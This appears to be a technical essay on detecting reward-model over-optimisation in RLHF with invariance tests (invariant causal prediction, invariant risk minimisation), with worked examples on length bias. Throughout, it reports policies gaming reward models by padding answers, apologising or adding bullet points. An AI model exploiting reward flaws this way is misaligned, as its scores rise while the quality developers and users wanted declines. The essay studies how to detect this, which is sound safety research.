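# Can invariance tests across sources of human feedback detect reward-model over-optimisation?

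## Reward models, over-optimisation and what a warning must show

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It suits tasks such as summarisation, where most people can say which of two summaries is better but few could define a good one. People cannot judge every answer produced during training, so developers fit a second model, the reward model, to a sample of human choices and then train the language model to earn high scores from it. The reward model only approximates human judgement, and with enough training against it, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. This is called over-optimisation. The question here is whether developers could detect it with an invariance test, which checks whether the features behind the score relate to human choices in the same way across several separate sources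 of feedback.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as one of three kinds of post-training, the training that follows a model's first pass over a huge body of text. The other two are fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. RLHF is used for style, helpfulness and other qualities that a program can't check, which also makes a faulty reward model hard to detect.

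### From paired answers to a trained policy

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, illustrates the steps. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers from hired labellers, using about 13,000 prompts. For a second set of 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked four to nine model answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and each pair counts as one human choice between two answers.

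To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of contests. Each answer $i$ has a positive strength $p_i$, and a judge picks $i$ over $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Write each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, so that the score $r_i$ can be any number, and divide top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$. The probability becomes $\sigma(r_i - r_j)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Fitting the reward model then means finding the parameters that make the recorded choices most likely, or equivalently minimising the average of

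$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big).$$

When the two scores are equal, this loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen answer is ahead by 2 and rises to 2.13 if it is behind by 2. If 73 people in 100 would pick the first answer, the average loss is lowest at a gap of $\log(73/27)$, or about 1. The loss depends only on the gap between scores. As Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so a raw score of 4 from one reward model can't be compared with a 4 from another. A model that reaches the right gap by counting words also gets the same loss as one that reaches it by tracking accuracy.

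In the last step developers train the language model itself, which in this role goes by the name of the policy. InstructGPT's policy answered some 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels, and an algorithm adjusted it to raise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

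Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ the model at the start of this step. The second term is the KL divergence. It is the average log ratio of an answer's probability under the current policy to its probability under the starting model, taken over answers drawn from the current policy. It is zero if the two models are identical, and it is the usual measure of how hard the policy has been optimised. A cruder method, which needs no training, is to sample $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest score. Its divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) sampled at most 12,500 answers in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, which gives a divergence of only about 8.4.

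*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) already used the penalty to stop the policy from moving too far from the original model. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for it. The penalty keeps the policy's answers varied and, more important here, keeps them close to the kind of answer the reward model was trained on. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact optimum of the objective as $\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. So if the reward model overrates one answer by $\delta$, the odds of that answer against a correctly scored rival grow by a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.04$, the setting used in *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), an error of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 12. Real runs need not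 reach the optimum, but they move towards it.

### Goal, label and score

This pipeline involves three things that are easy to confuse. The goal is what the developer wants, such as a faithful summary in under 48 tokens (word fragments). The label is one person's choice between two answers. The score is the output of the reward model, which is trained to predict labels.

Labels can miss the goal for mundane reasons. Stiennon and colleagues report that labellers in the 2019 project gave good marks to summaries the researchers thought fairly poor. Ouyang and colleagues note that their labellers had not written the prompts and had to guess what the user meant. These labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so chance accounts for a good part of any single label.

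A small experiment by Stiennon and colleagues measures both gaps in the case of length. Labellers made minimal edits to improve summaries, and a separate group of people then compared each edited version with the original. They preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time overall, but only 76.4% of the time when the edit had shortened the summary. The labels seem to have drifted from the goal here, though some of the drop may be fair, since a cut can lose information. The larger of the two reward models ranked the edited version higher in 82.8% of all cases, close to the human rate, but in only 62.6% of cases where the edit had shortened the summary. This drop of about 20 points is harder to justify, because the model was meant to predict human choices and it favoured length much more than people did.

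Singhal and colleagues found the same widening on three public data sets. A rule that always picks the longer answer matches the label 55.7% of the time for human judgements of answers to web questions, 59.6% for upvotes on technical questions and 63.1% for synthetic preferences. These preferences for length are weak, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports an even weaker one, with chosen answers averaging about 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Yet across sets of eight answers to the same prompt, the scores from Singhal and colleagues' reward models correlated with length at 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67. The reason seems to be how the models learn. They stayed close to undecided on most training pairs, and the pairs on which they became confident were largely ones where the longer answer had won. Their confident errors came mostly from favouring the longer answer.

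Training a policy against such a score makes its answers longer. On the web questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. To measure how much of the reward gain came from something other than length, Singhal and colleagues sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each bin. Only 2% of the gain remained, but that figure is weakly supported because the old and new answers hardly overlapped in length. With a stronger KL penalty, and so more overlap, 15% remained. On the technical questions, about half remained. Length therefore accounted for most of the gain on the web questions, though never for all of it.

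Reward models can be biased against long answers as well as towards them. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used school maths problems to compare how often reward models ranked a correct answer above a wrong one when the correct answer was concise (171 words on average) and when it was padded (477 words). An older model rewarded the padding. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove a preference for length, penalised it, sometimes enough to rank a short wrong answer above a long correct one. A monitor that checks only whether answers are getting longer would miss this bias against length.

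Length in these cases behaves as a spurious feature, one that predicts the label in the data but does not bear on what the label is meant to measure. Lamparth and colleagues formally define a feature as spurious if the expected true reward does not change with it when the prompt and all the other listed features are held fixed. Whether a feature counts as spurious therefore depends on which other features are listed and which answers are in the data. If "informativeness" is not listed, length will count as a legitimate feature, because longer answers do tend to contain more information. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds other candidates that are easy to count, including paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text.

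### Over-optimisation and the gold reward

A spurious feature in a reward model does little harm until a policy starts to exploit it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had come to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy apologised more and more, and the training run collapsed.

Over-optimisation is the stage at which further training raises the reward model's score but lowers true quality. A score that only rises faster than quality is inflated, and a policy whose score and quality both fall has some other problem. Stiennon and colleagues observed over-optimisation with human judges. They trained a range of policies against one reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavy optimisation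 made them worse, until the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with the labellers' choices.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trace over-optimisation to drift in the policy's answers. The reward model is trained on answers from the starting model, but the policy differs from that model after its first update. A limited reward model that best fits the old answers will generally not best fit the new ones, and they show that even unlimited data of the old kind does not fix this.

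Because human judges are expensive, most experiments replace them with a gold reward model, a stronger model that stands in for true human judgement. It labels the training pairs, a smaller reward model learns from those labels, and the experimenters can use the gold model to measure "true" quality at every step. Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and reward models with between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Since the gold model both defines the goal and supplies the labels, this design can show when the reward model's score departs from the labels, but it cannot test whether the labels themselves depart from the goal. Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate human disagreement, but this only adds noise, whereas real labellers may share a bias.

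### Where separate feedback sources come from

An invariance test needs at least two environments, which are data sets collected under different conditions. RLHF projects incidentally produce several kinds of environment.

The most obvious sources to compare are different pools of annotators. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% on the unseen group, against 72.4% on the groups used in training. The small drop suggests that the reward models generalise to new labellers, but it also shows why this test is poorly suited to exposing a proxy. If all five groups prefer long answers, a reward model that has learned to favour length will be almost as accurate on the fifth group as on the other four. Pools that differ more would help. Lamparth and colleagues note that estimates of how much a reward depends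 on a feature change with who does the labelling, and they separate human labels from those of language models.

Feedback can also be divided by collection period. In the 2019 project, labels could arrive while the policy was training, and the reward model was refitted periodically. Stiennon and colleagues sent labellers large batches, retrained on all the labels collected so far and revised their procedures as they went. Early and late batches may therefore differ simultaneously in the instructions, the labellers' experience and the answers shown to them.

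Different products can also serve as separate sources of feedback. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe feedback from OpenAI's users as a continuous stream of preference data, and a company with a coding tool and a general chatbot has two such streams. The three data sets of Singhal and colleagues are a rough public equivalent. The rate at which the longer answer is preferred varies among them from 55.7% to 63.1%, but the type of question and the source of the label also vary, so it is hard to say which of these caused the difference.

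Policy checkpoints, the versions of the policy saved during training, come closest to reproducing over-optimisation because their answers change in the direction that optimisation pushes them. InstructGPT's comparisons came mostly from the fine-tuned starting models, with some from later policies. The newest checkpoint is the one that matters, but its answers have no labels until someone pays for them.

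### What a useful flag must do

A flag is a warning that a run is over-optimising or is about to. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EvalStop*, evaluate this as a detection problem. They built a simulator of a training service and used it to compare rules for stopping a run. In the simulator, 60% of RLHF runs reach their best quality between 55% and 75% of the way through and then decline, while the rest keep improving.

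| Stopping rule | Over-optimised runs caught | Healthy runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| At a fixed point in training | 100% | 64.5% |
| When the training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| After two falls in a row in measured quality | 99.3% | 1.5% |

The last row makes its rule look better than it would be in practice. Quality in the simulated healthy runs falls only through noise, and the rule uses direct measurements of quality, which a developer without fresh evaluations lacks. The row is best treated as a benchmark for signals that are easier to obtain. The other two rows are more instructive because they show that a rule can catch every bad run and still be useless.

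First, a flag should fire before true quality peaks, or near enough to the peak that the developer can go back to a saved checkpoint. The two-falls rule always fires somewhat late. With quality measured every 15% of the run, the second fall arrives more than 15% of the run after the peak. This is acceptable for Zhang and colleagues because their program keeps the best checkpoint, so the delay wastes only computing time. When they measured quality only every 30% of the run, the rule saved less than 1% of the planned computing.

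False alarms matter more when over-optimisation is rarer. If one run in twenty over-optimises, about a fifth of the alarms from the two-falls rule would be false. For the loss rule, the share would be more than nine in ten, and developers would soon learn to ignore its alarms.

A flag also has to be based on answers that the current policy writes. Lamparth and colleagues penalised length while training a small model, and its answers became shorter. They also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions, and neither of these changes happened without the penalty. They prove that no statistic computed on a fixed audit set can distinguish a repair that worked from one that moved the bias elsewhere, even if the auditor knows the true reward, but that tracking several features of the trained policy's own answers can distinguish them.

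A warning must also be compared with the direct check, which is to ask people which answers they prefer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes held-out human judgements among the tests that a finished system must face whatever its reward score. Ackermann and colleagues call new comparisons costly and slow, and the training set of Stiennon and colleagues took thousands of labeller hours, but that set held about 65,000 comparisons and a check needs far fewer. If people prefer the older checkpoint's answers 55% of the time, about 400 comparisons are enough to put that result two standard errors from an even split. A warning that depends on fresh labels at each checkpoint must therefore use fewer than 400, or detect something that those judgements would miss, such as a bias that all the labellers share.

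## How invariance methods separate stable from spurious features

If annotators favour accurate answers equally in every feedback source but favour longer answers more often in one source than in another, an invariance method treats accuracy as stable and length as suspect. A small example with invented numbers shows how this works and how much the result depends on the choice of sources.

### Two pools of comparisons

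Suppose two equally large pools of annotators compare pairs of answers, which appear in random order. The label $Y$ is $+1$ if the annotator prefers the first answer, the feature $Q$ is $+1$ if the first answer is better, and the feature $L$ is $+1$ if the first answer is longer. Each is $-1$ if the same is true of the second answer instead. In both pools, the better answer wins 75% of the time. The longer answer wins 90% of the time in pool A and 80% in pool B. Among comparisons with the same label, $Q$ and $L$ are independent.

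The numbers come from *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021), which generates the label first and then the two features as noisy copies of it. In real feedback, the answers exist before anyone judges them. This difference doesn't change the results, which depend only on how often each combination of $Q$, $L$ and $Y$ occurs (the joint distribution).

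Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is ordinary training on the pooled data. It looks for the predictor $f$ with the lowest average loss, here the squared loss $\tfrac12(f-Y)^2$, and the best prediction for each kind of pair is then the average label. Over both pools together the longer answer wins 85% of the time. So if the first answer is better but shorter, the odds that it wins are $0.75 \times 0.15$ to $0.25 \times 0.85$, and the prediction is

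$$f_{\text{ERM}} = \frac{0.1125 - 0.2125}{0.1125 + 0.2125} \approx -0.31.$$

The negative sign means that ERM favours the longer, worse answer. If the first answer is both better and longer, the prediction is 0.89. The other two cases swap the answers, which reverses the sign. ERM therefore always picks the longer answer, and quality only changes the size of the prediction.

Relying on length is the right choice for pools A and B, since picking the longer answer matches the label 85% of the time and picking the better one only 75%. In a hypothetical third pool, the better answer still wins 75% of the time but the longer one wins only 10%, so ERM is wrong 90% of the time. Such a complete reversal is extreme, though a policy that pads its weak answers pushes in that direction. The table compares ERM's squared loss with that of the predictor $0.5\,Q$, which ignores length, and with that of a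 constant prediction of zero.

| Predictor | Pool A | Pool B | Third pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.167 | 0.269 | 0.985 |
| Quality only, $0.5\,Q$ | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Constant, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The quality-only predictor is invariant, meaning that the expected label given its output is the same in every environment. When it outputs 0.5, the average label is 0.5 in all three pools. It also has a higher loss than the ERM predictor on both training pools, A and B, so no amount of extra data from them would lead ERM to it. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) makes this point about language models in general: a model of the true process can have a higher training error than one that relies on spurious correlations.

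### Invariant causal prediction

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) searches for stable features by testing sets of them. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start from a structural equation, a rule that produces the label from its direct causes and some random noise:

$$Y^e = g\big(X^e_{S^*},\, \varepsilon^e\big), \qquad \varepsilon^e \text{ independent of } X^e_{S^*}.$$

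Here $e$ is the environment, $X^e$ contains all the recorded features, and $S^*$ is the set of features that directly cause the label. The features may have any distribution, which may change between environments, but the function $g$ and the noise distribution must stay the same. This assumption, called modularity, means that environments may differ in anything except the process that produces the label.

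In *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, Bühlmann (2018) requires that an environment neither act on the label directly nor change how the features produce it. Ideally, it should also change the features a great deal. Policy checkpoints meet these conditions fairly well if the same annotators judge their answers under the same instructions, because only the answers change. Annotator pools meet them badly if their tastes differ, because taste is part of what produces the label.

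The two-pool example shows how easily the modularity assumption can fail. Length can't be related to the label only through its correlation with quality there, because it would then match the label at most 75% of the time. Either the annotators reward length itself, or the data collection ties length to the label, for example through a filter that drops comparisons in which the shorter answer won. If pool A's annotators like long answers more than pool B's do, modularity is false. The theory would then no longer explain why quality looks stable, although it would still look stable because the calculations depend only on the joint distribution.

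Given modularity, the label has the same distribution in every environment once the direct causes are known. ICP turns this into a hypothesis that it can test for any set $S$ of features. In the notation of Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, the hypothesis is

$$H_{0,S}:\quad Y \perp E \mid X_S,$$

which means that, for someone who already knows the features in $S$, learning which environment a comparison came from says nothing more about its label. With two features there are four sets to test.

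| Features in the set | Outcome compared | Pool A | Pool B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | First answer wins | 50% | 50% | Passes |
| Quality | Better answer wins | 75% | 75% | Passes |
| Length | Longer answer wins | 90% | 80% | Fails |
| Quality and length | Better answer wins when it is the shorter one | 25% | 43% | Fails |

With real data these percentages are estimates, so ICP needs a statistical test. One test that Peters and colleagues propose fits a single model to the pooled data and compares the average and variance of its errors across environments. For the set containing only length, the pooled prediction is $0.7\,L$, and its average error is zero in both pools because the order of the answers is random. The variance of the errors is 0.37 in pool A and 0.65 in pool B, so only the comparison of variances would reveal the difference.

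ICP then reports only the features that every passing set contains:

$$\hat S = \bigcap_{S:\; H_{0,S}\ \text{not rejected}} S.$$

The intersection is what controls false positives. The true set $S^*$ satisfies the hypothesis, so a valid test at level $\alpha$ wrongly rejects it with probability at most $\alpha$. As long as the test does not reject it, $S^*$ is one of the sets in the intersection, and the intersection can't contain anything outside it. Hence

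$$P(\hat S \subseteq S^*) \;\ge\; P(H_{0,S^*}\ \text{not rejected}) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha.$$

With 20 features, ICP may test more than a million subsets, but its guarantee needs no correction for multiple testing because a false positive requires an error on one particular set. Showing that a test for text features can hold its error rate at $\alpha$ is a separate, harder problem.

Because of this caution, ICP often identifies no causes. In the example, the empty set passes along with the set containing quality, so their intersection is empty. The empty set passes whenever annotators see pairs in random order, because the first answer then wins half the time in every pool, whatever the annotators like. Standard ICP therefore can't find a cause of preference in randomly ordered pairs.

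Invariant causal prediction (ICP) can identify quality as the stable feature when annotators approve or reject one answer at a time. Suppose their verdict matches quality 75% of the time in both pools, while length matches the verdict 90% of the time in pool A and 80% in pool B. Half of pool A's answers are good, compared with 80% of pool B's. The approval rate is then 50% in A and 65% in B, so the empty set of features fails the invariance test. Length by itself also fails, because annotators approve 10% of short answers in A and 32% in B. Quality and length together fail too. Only quality by itself passes, so ICP returns quality.

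Closely related features can also produce an empty result. Heinze-Deml and colleagues looked for the causes of national fertility rates, using continents as environments. One set that passed the test contained only the death rate of children under five. Two others contained the infant death rate and various economic measures instead, so no feature appeared in all three. They deal with this by reporting "defining sets", groups of features of which at least one must be a cause, and the two death rates formed such a group. A developer who records both word count and paragraph count should expect the same problem, and defining sets would help. They would not help with randomly ordered pairs, because the empty set then passes the test and no group of features can overlap with it.

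### Invariant risk minimisation

ICP needs a list of features to test, and a reward model reads raw text. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) instead learns the features. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, split a predictor into two parts: a representation $\Phi$, which turns the input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. They look for a representation on which one classifier is the best possible in every environment at once. Writing $R^e$ for the average loss in environment $e$, the problem is

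$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_e R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R^e(\bar w \circ \Phi)\ \text{ for every } e.$$

If the representation keeps only length, the best prediction is $0.8\,L$ in pool A and $0.6\,L$ in pool B, so no classifier is best in both. If it keeps only quality, the best prediction is $0.5\,Q$ in both. Kamath and colleagues show that only two predictors satisfy the constraint in this example, $0.5\,Q$ and the constant 0, and that any two pools with different rates for length are enough to show this. IRM then selects the one with the lower loss, $0.5\,Q$, so it finds quality from the same comparisons for which ICP returns nothing. ICP returns nothing because it keeps only the features that all the stable sets share.

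The constraint is hard to impose on a neural network because checking it requires a separate minimisation for each environment, repeated whenever $\Phi$ changes. IRMv1, the version researchers use in practice, replaces the constraint with a penalty, which Arjovsky and colleagues derive in several steps.

"Invariant Risk Minimization" first replaces the constraint with a penalty, adding $\lambda\, D(w, \Phi, e)$ to the loss for each environment. $D$ measures how far $w$ is from the best classifier in that environment, and $\lambda$ balances prediction against invariance.

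The obvious choice for $D$ is the squared distance between $w$ and the best classifier, but it behaves badly. Suppose that the representation contains quality and a shrunken copy of length, $c\,L$. As $c$ approaches zero, the representation approaches the invariant one, yet the best classifier undoes the shrinking by putting an ever larger weight on $c\,L$. The distance therefore grows without limit just before the point where it should vanish. Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this by measuring how far $w$ is from satisfying the equations that define the best linear classifier under squared loss:

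$$D(w,\Phi,e) = \Big\| \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi^\top\Phi\big]\,w - \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi^\top Y\big] \Big\|^2 .$$

The expression inside the bars is the gradient of the loss $\tfrac12(\Phi w - Y)^2$ with respect to $w$. It is zero exactly when $w$ is the best linear classifier, and it changes smoothly with $\Phi$.

One loophole remains. Training could shrink $\Phi$ and enlarge $w$ by the same factor, which leaves every prediction unchanged but drives the penalty towards zero. The solution is to fix $w$. Any invertible change to the classifier can be absorbed into the representation, so fixing $w$ gives up nothing, and for linear classifiers a single number is enough. Arjovsky and colleagues set it to 1, so that $\Phi$ itself outputs the prediction, and extend the gradient penalty to other convex losses:

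$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_e \Big[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi)\big\|^2 \Big].$$

The number $w$ is a dummy multiplier that stays fixed at 1 during training. Its gradient shows whether scaling every prediction slightly up or down would reduce the loss in that environment. For squared loss the gradient is $\mathbb{E}[(\Phi - Y)\,\Phi]$. For the quality-only predictor this is $0.25 - 0.25 = 0$ in both pools. For the ERM predictor it is $-0.042$ in pool A and $+0.042$ in pool B, because predictions about 7% larger would fit pool A best and predictions about 8% smaller would fit pool B best. These gradients cancel in the pooled data, so the disagreement has no effect on ordinary training. IRMv1 squares each gradient before adding them, so they can't cancel.

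ERM's total penalty is only about 0.0036, however, while its loss over the two pools is 0.31 lower than the quality-only predictor's. The quality-only predictor therefore has the lower penalised loss only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 87. As Kamath and colleagues note, no rule derived from the training pools alone gives the right $\lambda$.

For a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, the dummy number multiplies the gap between two answers' scores. The penalty is then zero only if making all the gaps slightly wider or narrower would not improve predictions for any feedback source. This requirement is much weaker than full invariance and causes several of IRMv1's failures.

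IRMv1 does work on inputs larger than two bits when the conditions are right. Arjovsky and colleagues built an image version with the same percentages, in which the shape of a handwritten digit stands for quality and its colour for length. When the link between colour and label was reversed, ERM's accuracy fell from 87.4% in training to 17.1%, while IRMv1's fell from 70.8% to 66.9%. A model without access to colour scored 73.0%. The comparison favours IRMv1 because the researchers chose its settings partly by its results in the reversed environment.

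Experiments on text give more relevant evidence. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on top of a fixed language model, using three data sets. One had 80,000 training examples of book reviews that readers had voted helpful or unhelpful, which is quite close to human feedback. The researchers created shortcuts in three ways: inserting words that depended on the label, letting a hidden common cause influence both the label and the inserted words, and selecting examples so that an existing feature matched the label more often than it should. In two of these set-ups, the shortcut matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. When the link between shortcut and label was reversed, IRMv1 beat ERM in all nine combinations of data set and shortcut type, by between 6.9 and 58.1 percentage points.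 On data like the training data, it did worse than ERM by between 2.2 and 11.7 points.

The result for selected examples matters most for reward models, because filtering comparisons can make length correlate with the label in the same way. But the researchers knew what the shortcut was and built environments in which its strength differed by 20 points. Across the three public data sets of Singhal and colleagues, the strength of the length shortcut differs by only about seven points.

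### What a stable relation proves

If a set of features passes a perfect invariance test, it is tempting to conclude that those features cause the label. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, works out exactly which sets pass. Under modularity and two further conditions, they are

$$\{\,S : \text{PA}(Y) \subseteq S \ \text{ and }\ S \cap \text{DE}(Y) = \varnothing\,\},$$

where $\text{PA}(Y)$ is the set of direct causes of the label and $\text{DE}(Y)$ is the set of its effects, direct or indirect. A passing set must contain all the causes and none of the effects, but it may contain anything else.

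Suppose that better answers tend to have bullet points, but that annotators don't care about bullet points once they know which answer is better. Adding bullet points to a model that already uses quality then changes no prediction in any pool, so the set containing both features also passes the invariance test. The direct causes, here quality alone, are only the smallest set that passes. The extra feature doesn't harm prediction, because a well-fitted model gives it no weight once quality is available, but passing the test can't certify that the feature is legitimate.

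Patel's two further conditions apply to the environments. The first, descendant activation, requires the environments to disturb the effects of the label, so that any feature set containing an effect fails the invariance test. In the original form of the two-bit problem, length is an effect of the label, and the condition is met because the longer answer wins 90% of the time in one pool and 80% in the other. If it won 90% of the time in both, length would pass the test, and IRM would produce the same predictor as ERM. These methods therefore cannot detect a bias that all sources share equally.

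The other condition, parent activation, requires the environments to disturb the causes, so that any set missing a cause fails. This condition matters more for proxies. Suppose two pools both contain pairs in which only one answer has bullet points, and that answer is the better one in 80% of them. The answer with bullet points then wins 65% of the time in both pools, and bullet points pass the invariance test on their own. A reward model that scored only bullet points would look stable until a policy began to put them in its weak answers. Only an environment in which the link between bullet points and quality has changed can reveal the problem, and this is a strong reason to include answers from recent checkpoints.

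Changing the causes may not be enough if their effect on the label is limited. If annotators reject every answer that contains a factual error, a pool of such answers can't show how they judge tone. Patel therefore also requires that changes in the causes affect the label and do not cancel out. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) has much the same conditions: omitting a true predictor or adding a spurious one must break invariance, and spurious predictors must not exactly compensate for missing true ones.

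Patel checked the theory on simulated data with known causes. With eight features, three of them causes, the test accepted 92% to 100% of the sets that contained all three causes and one harmless extra feature. When Patel stopped the environments from disturbing the causes in larger simulations, the overlap between the features in the intersection and the true causes fell from 0.41 to 0.03, where 1 is a perfect match. The procedure mostly returned almost no features, rather than the wrong ones. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) also warns that ICP's output easily collapses to the empty set when the environments differ too little. An empty result from ICP is therefore not evidence that a reward model is either sound or faulty.

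IRM has no comparable safeguard. Arjovsky and colleagues show that a predictor is invariant across every environment that modularity allows if and only if it relies on the direct causes alone, but a developer has only a few of those environments. For linear models, they prove that invariance across the training environments extends to all the others if there are more than $d - r + d/r$ sufficiently different training environments, where $d$ is the number of features and $r$ is the number of independent directions that the representation keeps. With ten features and one direction, that means at least 20 environments. They call this bound pessimistic because two environments were enough in their experiments. They have no equivalent result for nonlinear models such as neural networks. *Causal Effect Identification in Heterogeneous Environments from Higher-Order Moments* (2025) accordingly treats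 IRM as a method for robust prediction that is not guaranteed to find causes.

Dividing up one data set is an easy way to create more environments, but a random split can't separate stable features from spurious ones, because it produces two samples of the same distribution. Peters and colleagues allow a split by any variable that the label does not influence, such as the date of collection or the topic of the prompt. Splitting by whether the longer answer won would use the label itself, and could make a stable feature look unstable.

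The environments must also overlap. An invariance test compares how similar inputs are labelled in different environments, so it is meaningful only on their common support, the inputs that occur in all of them. This requirement is in tension with the need for environments that differ widely. In the two-bit example, every combination of quality and length occurs in every pool, but Singhal and colleagues found that answers from before and after training hardly overlapped in length. If a late checkpoint writes only answers longer than any in the original data, we can't tell from the labels on its answers whether annotators still treat length as they did before.

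## Where invariant risk minimisation fails

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) can fail because its practical form is an approximation, because there are too few feedback sources or too few labels from each, or because the network is large enough to memorise its training data. More labels from the same sources reduce sampling noise and make memorising harder, but they do not fix the approximation or make up for missing sources.

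### Extra solutions to the gradient condition

IRM ignored length in the two-pool example, where the better answer won 75% of the time. Kamath and colleagues show that the result changes with other percentages. Suppose the better answer wins 90% of the time in both pools, while the longer answer wins 80% of the time in one and 75% in the other. Quality is still stable across the pools and now predicts the winner better than length does, so the problem looks easier.

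The table compares three predictors on these two pools and on a reversed pool, in which the longer answer wins 10% of the time. "Scalar IRM" is the limit of IRMv1 as its penalty weight $\lambda$ grows. It requires the gradient with respect to the dummy multiplier to be exactly zero in every training pool.

| Predictor | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Loss, 80% pool | Loss, 75% pool | Loss, reversed pool |
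|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.692 | 0.246 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Scalar IRM | 0.625 | 0.331 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| True IRM | 0.800 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Scalar IRM relies on length more than ordinary training does, which is the opposite of its purpose. To see why, write the predictor as $f = w_Q Q + w_L L$. Let $a$ be the average of $QY$, which is $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ in both pools, and let $b$ be the average of $LY$, which is 0.6 in one pool and 0.5 in the other. The gradient condition $\mathbb{E}[(f-Y)f]=0$ then becomes

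$$\big(w_Q^2 + w_L^2 - a\,w_Q\big) + b\,w_L\big(2a\,w_Q - 1\big) = 0.$$

Only $b$ differs between the pools, so both terms have to vanish. If $w_L = 0$, the solutions are the constant predictor and the quality-only predictor, as intended. But the second term also vanishes when $w_Q = 1/(2a) = 0.625$, and the first term then gives

$$w_L = \pm\sqrt{\tfrac12 - \tfrac{1}{4a^2}} \approx \pm 0.331.$$

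The solution with a positive weight on length has the lowest training loss of these four, so scalar IRM selects it. Adding more pools of the same kind would not rule it out, because it satisfies the equation for every value of $b$.

The condition accepts these solutions because it tests only the overall scale of the predictions. In the 80% pool, the selected predictor outputs 0.96 when the better answer is longer, and the average label is 0.95. When the better answer is shorter, it outputs 0.29 and the average label is 0.38. The first prediction is too high and the second too low, and their effects on the gradient cancel exactly. They also cancel in the reversed pool, where the outputs are the same but the average labels are 0 and 0.98. A developer who computed the gradient on that pool would therefore find nothing wrong, despite the loss of 0.38.

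Increasing the penalty makes the problem worse here. As $\lambda$ rises from zero, IRMv1's solution moves smoothly from the ERM predictor to the scalar IRM predictor, and its weight on length grows. Accuracy would not reveal this, because all three predictors always pick the better answer, even in the reversed pool. They differ only in how large a gap they put between the scores of two answers. That gap matters for a reward model because a policy in training gains from every increase in its score.

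This failure seems unlikely on raw comparisons, but more likely on data from which developers have removed the close calls. The extra solutions exist only if $a^2 > \tfrac12$, meaning the better answer wins more than about 85% of the time. The labellers in the InstructGPT project agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If they each picked the better answer independently and at the same rate, that rate was about 84%, just below the limit. With the logistic loss, which reward models use, the limit is about 92%. Even in the 90% example, scalar IRM selects the faulty solution only if the longer answer wins more than about 72% of the time on average. In the public data sets that Singhal and colleagues studied, it won at most 63.1% of the time.

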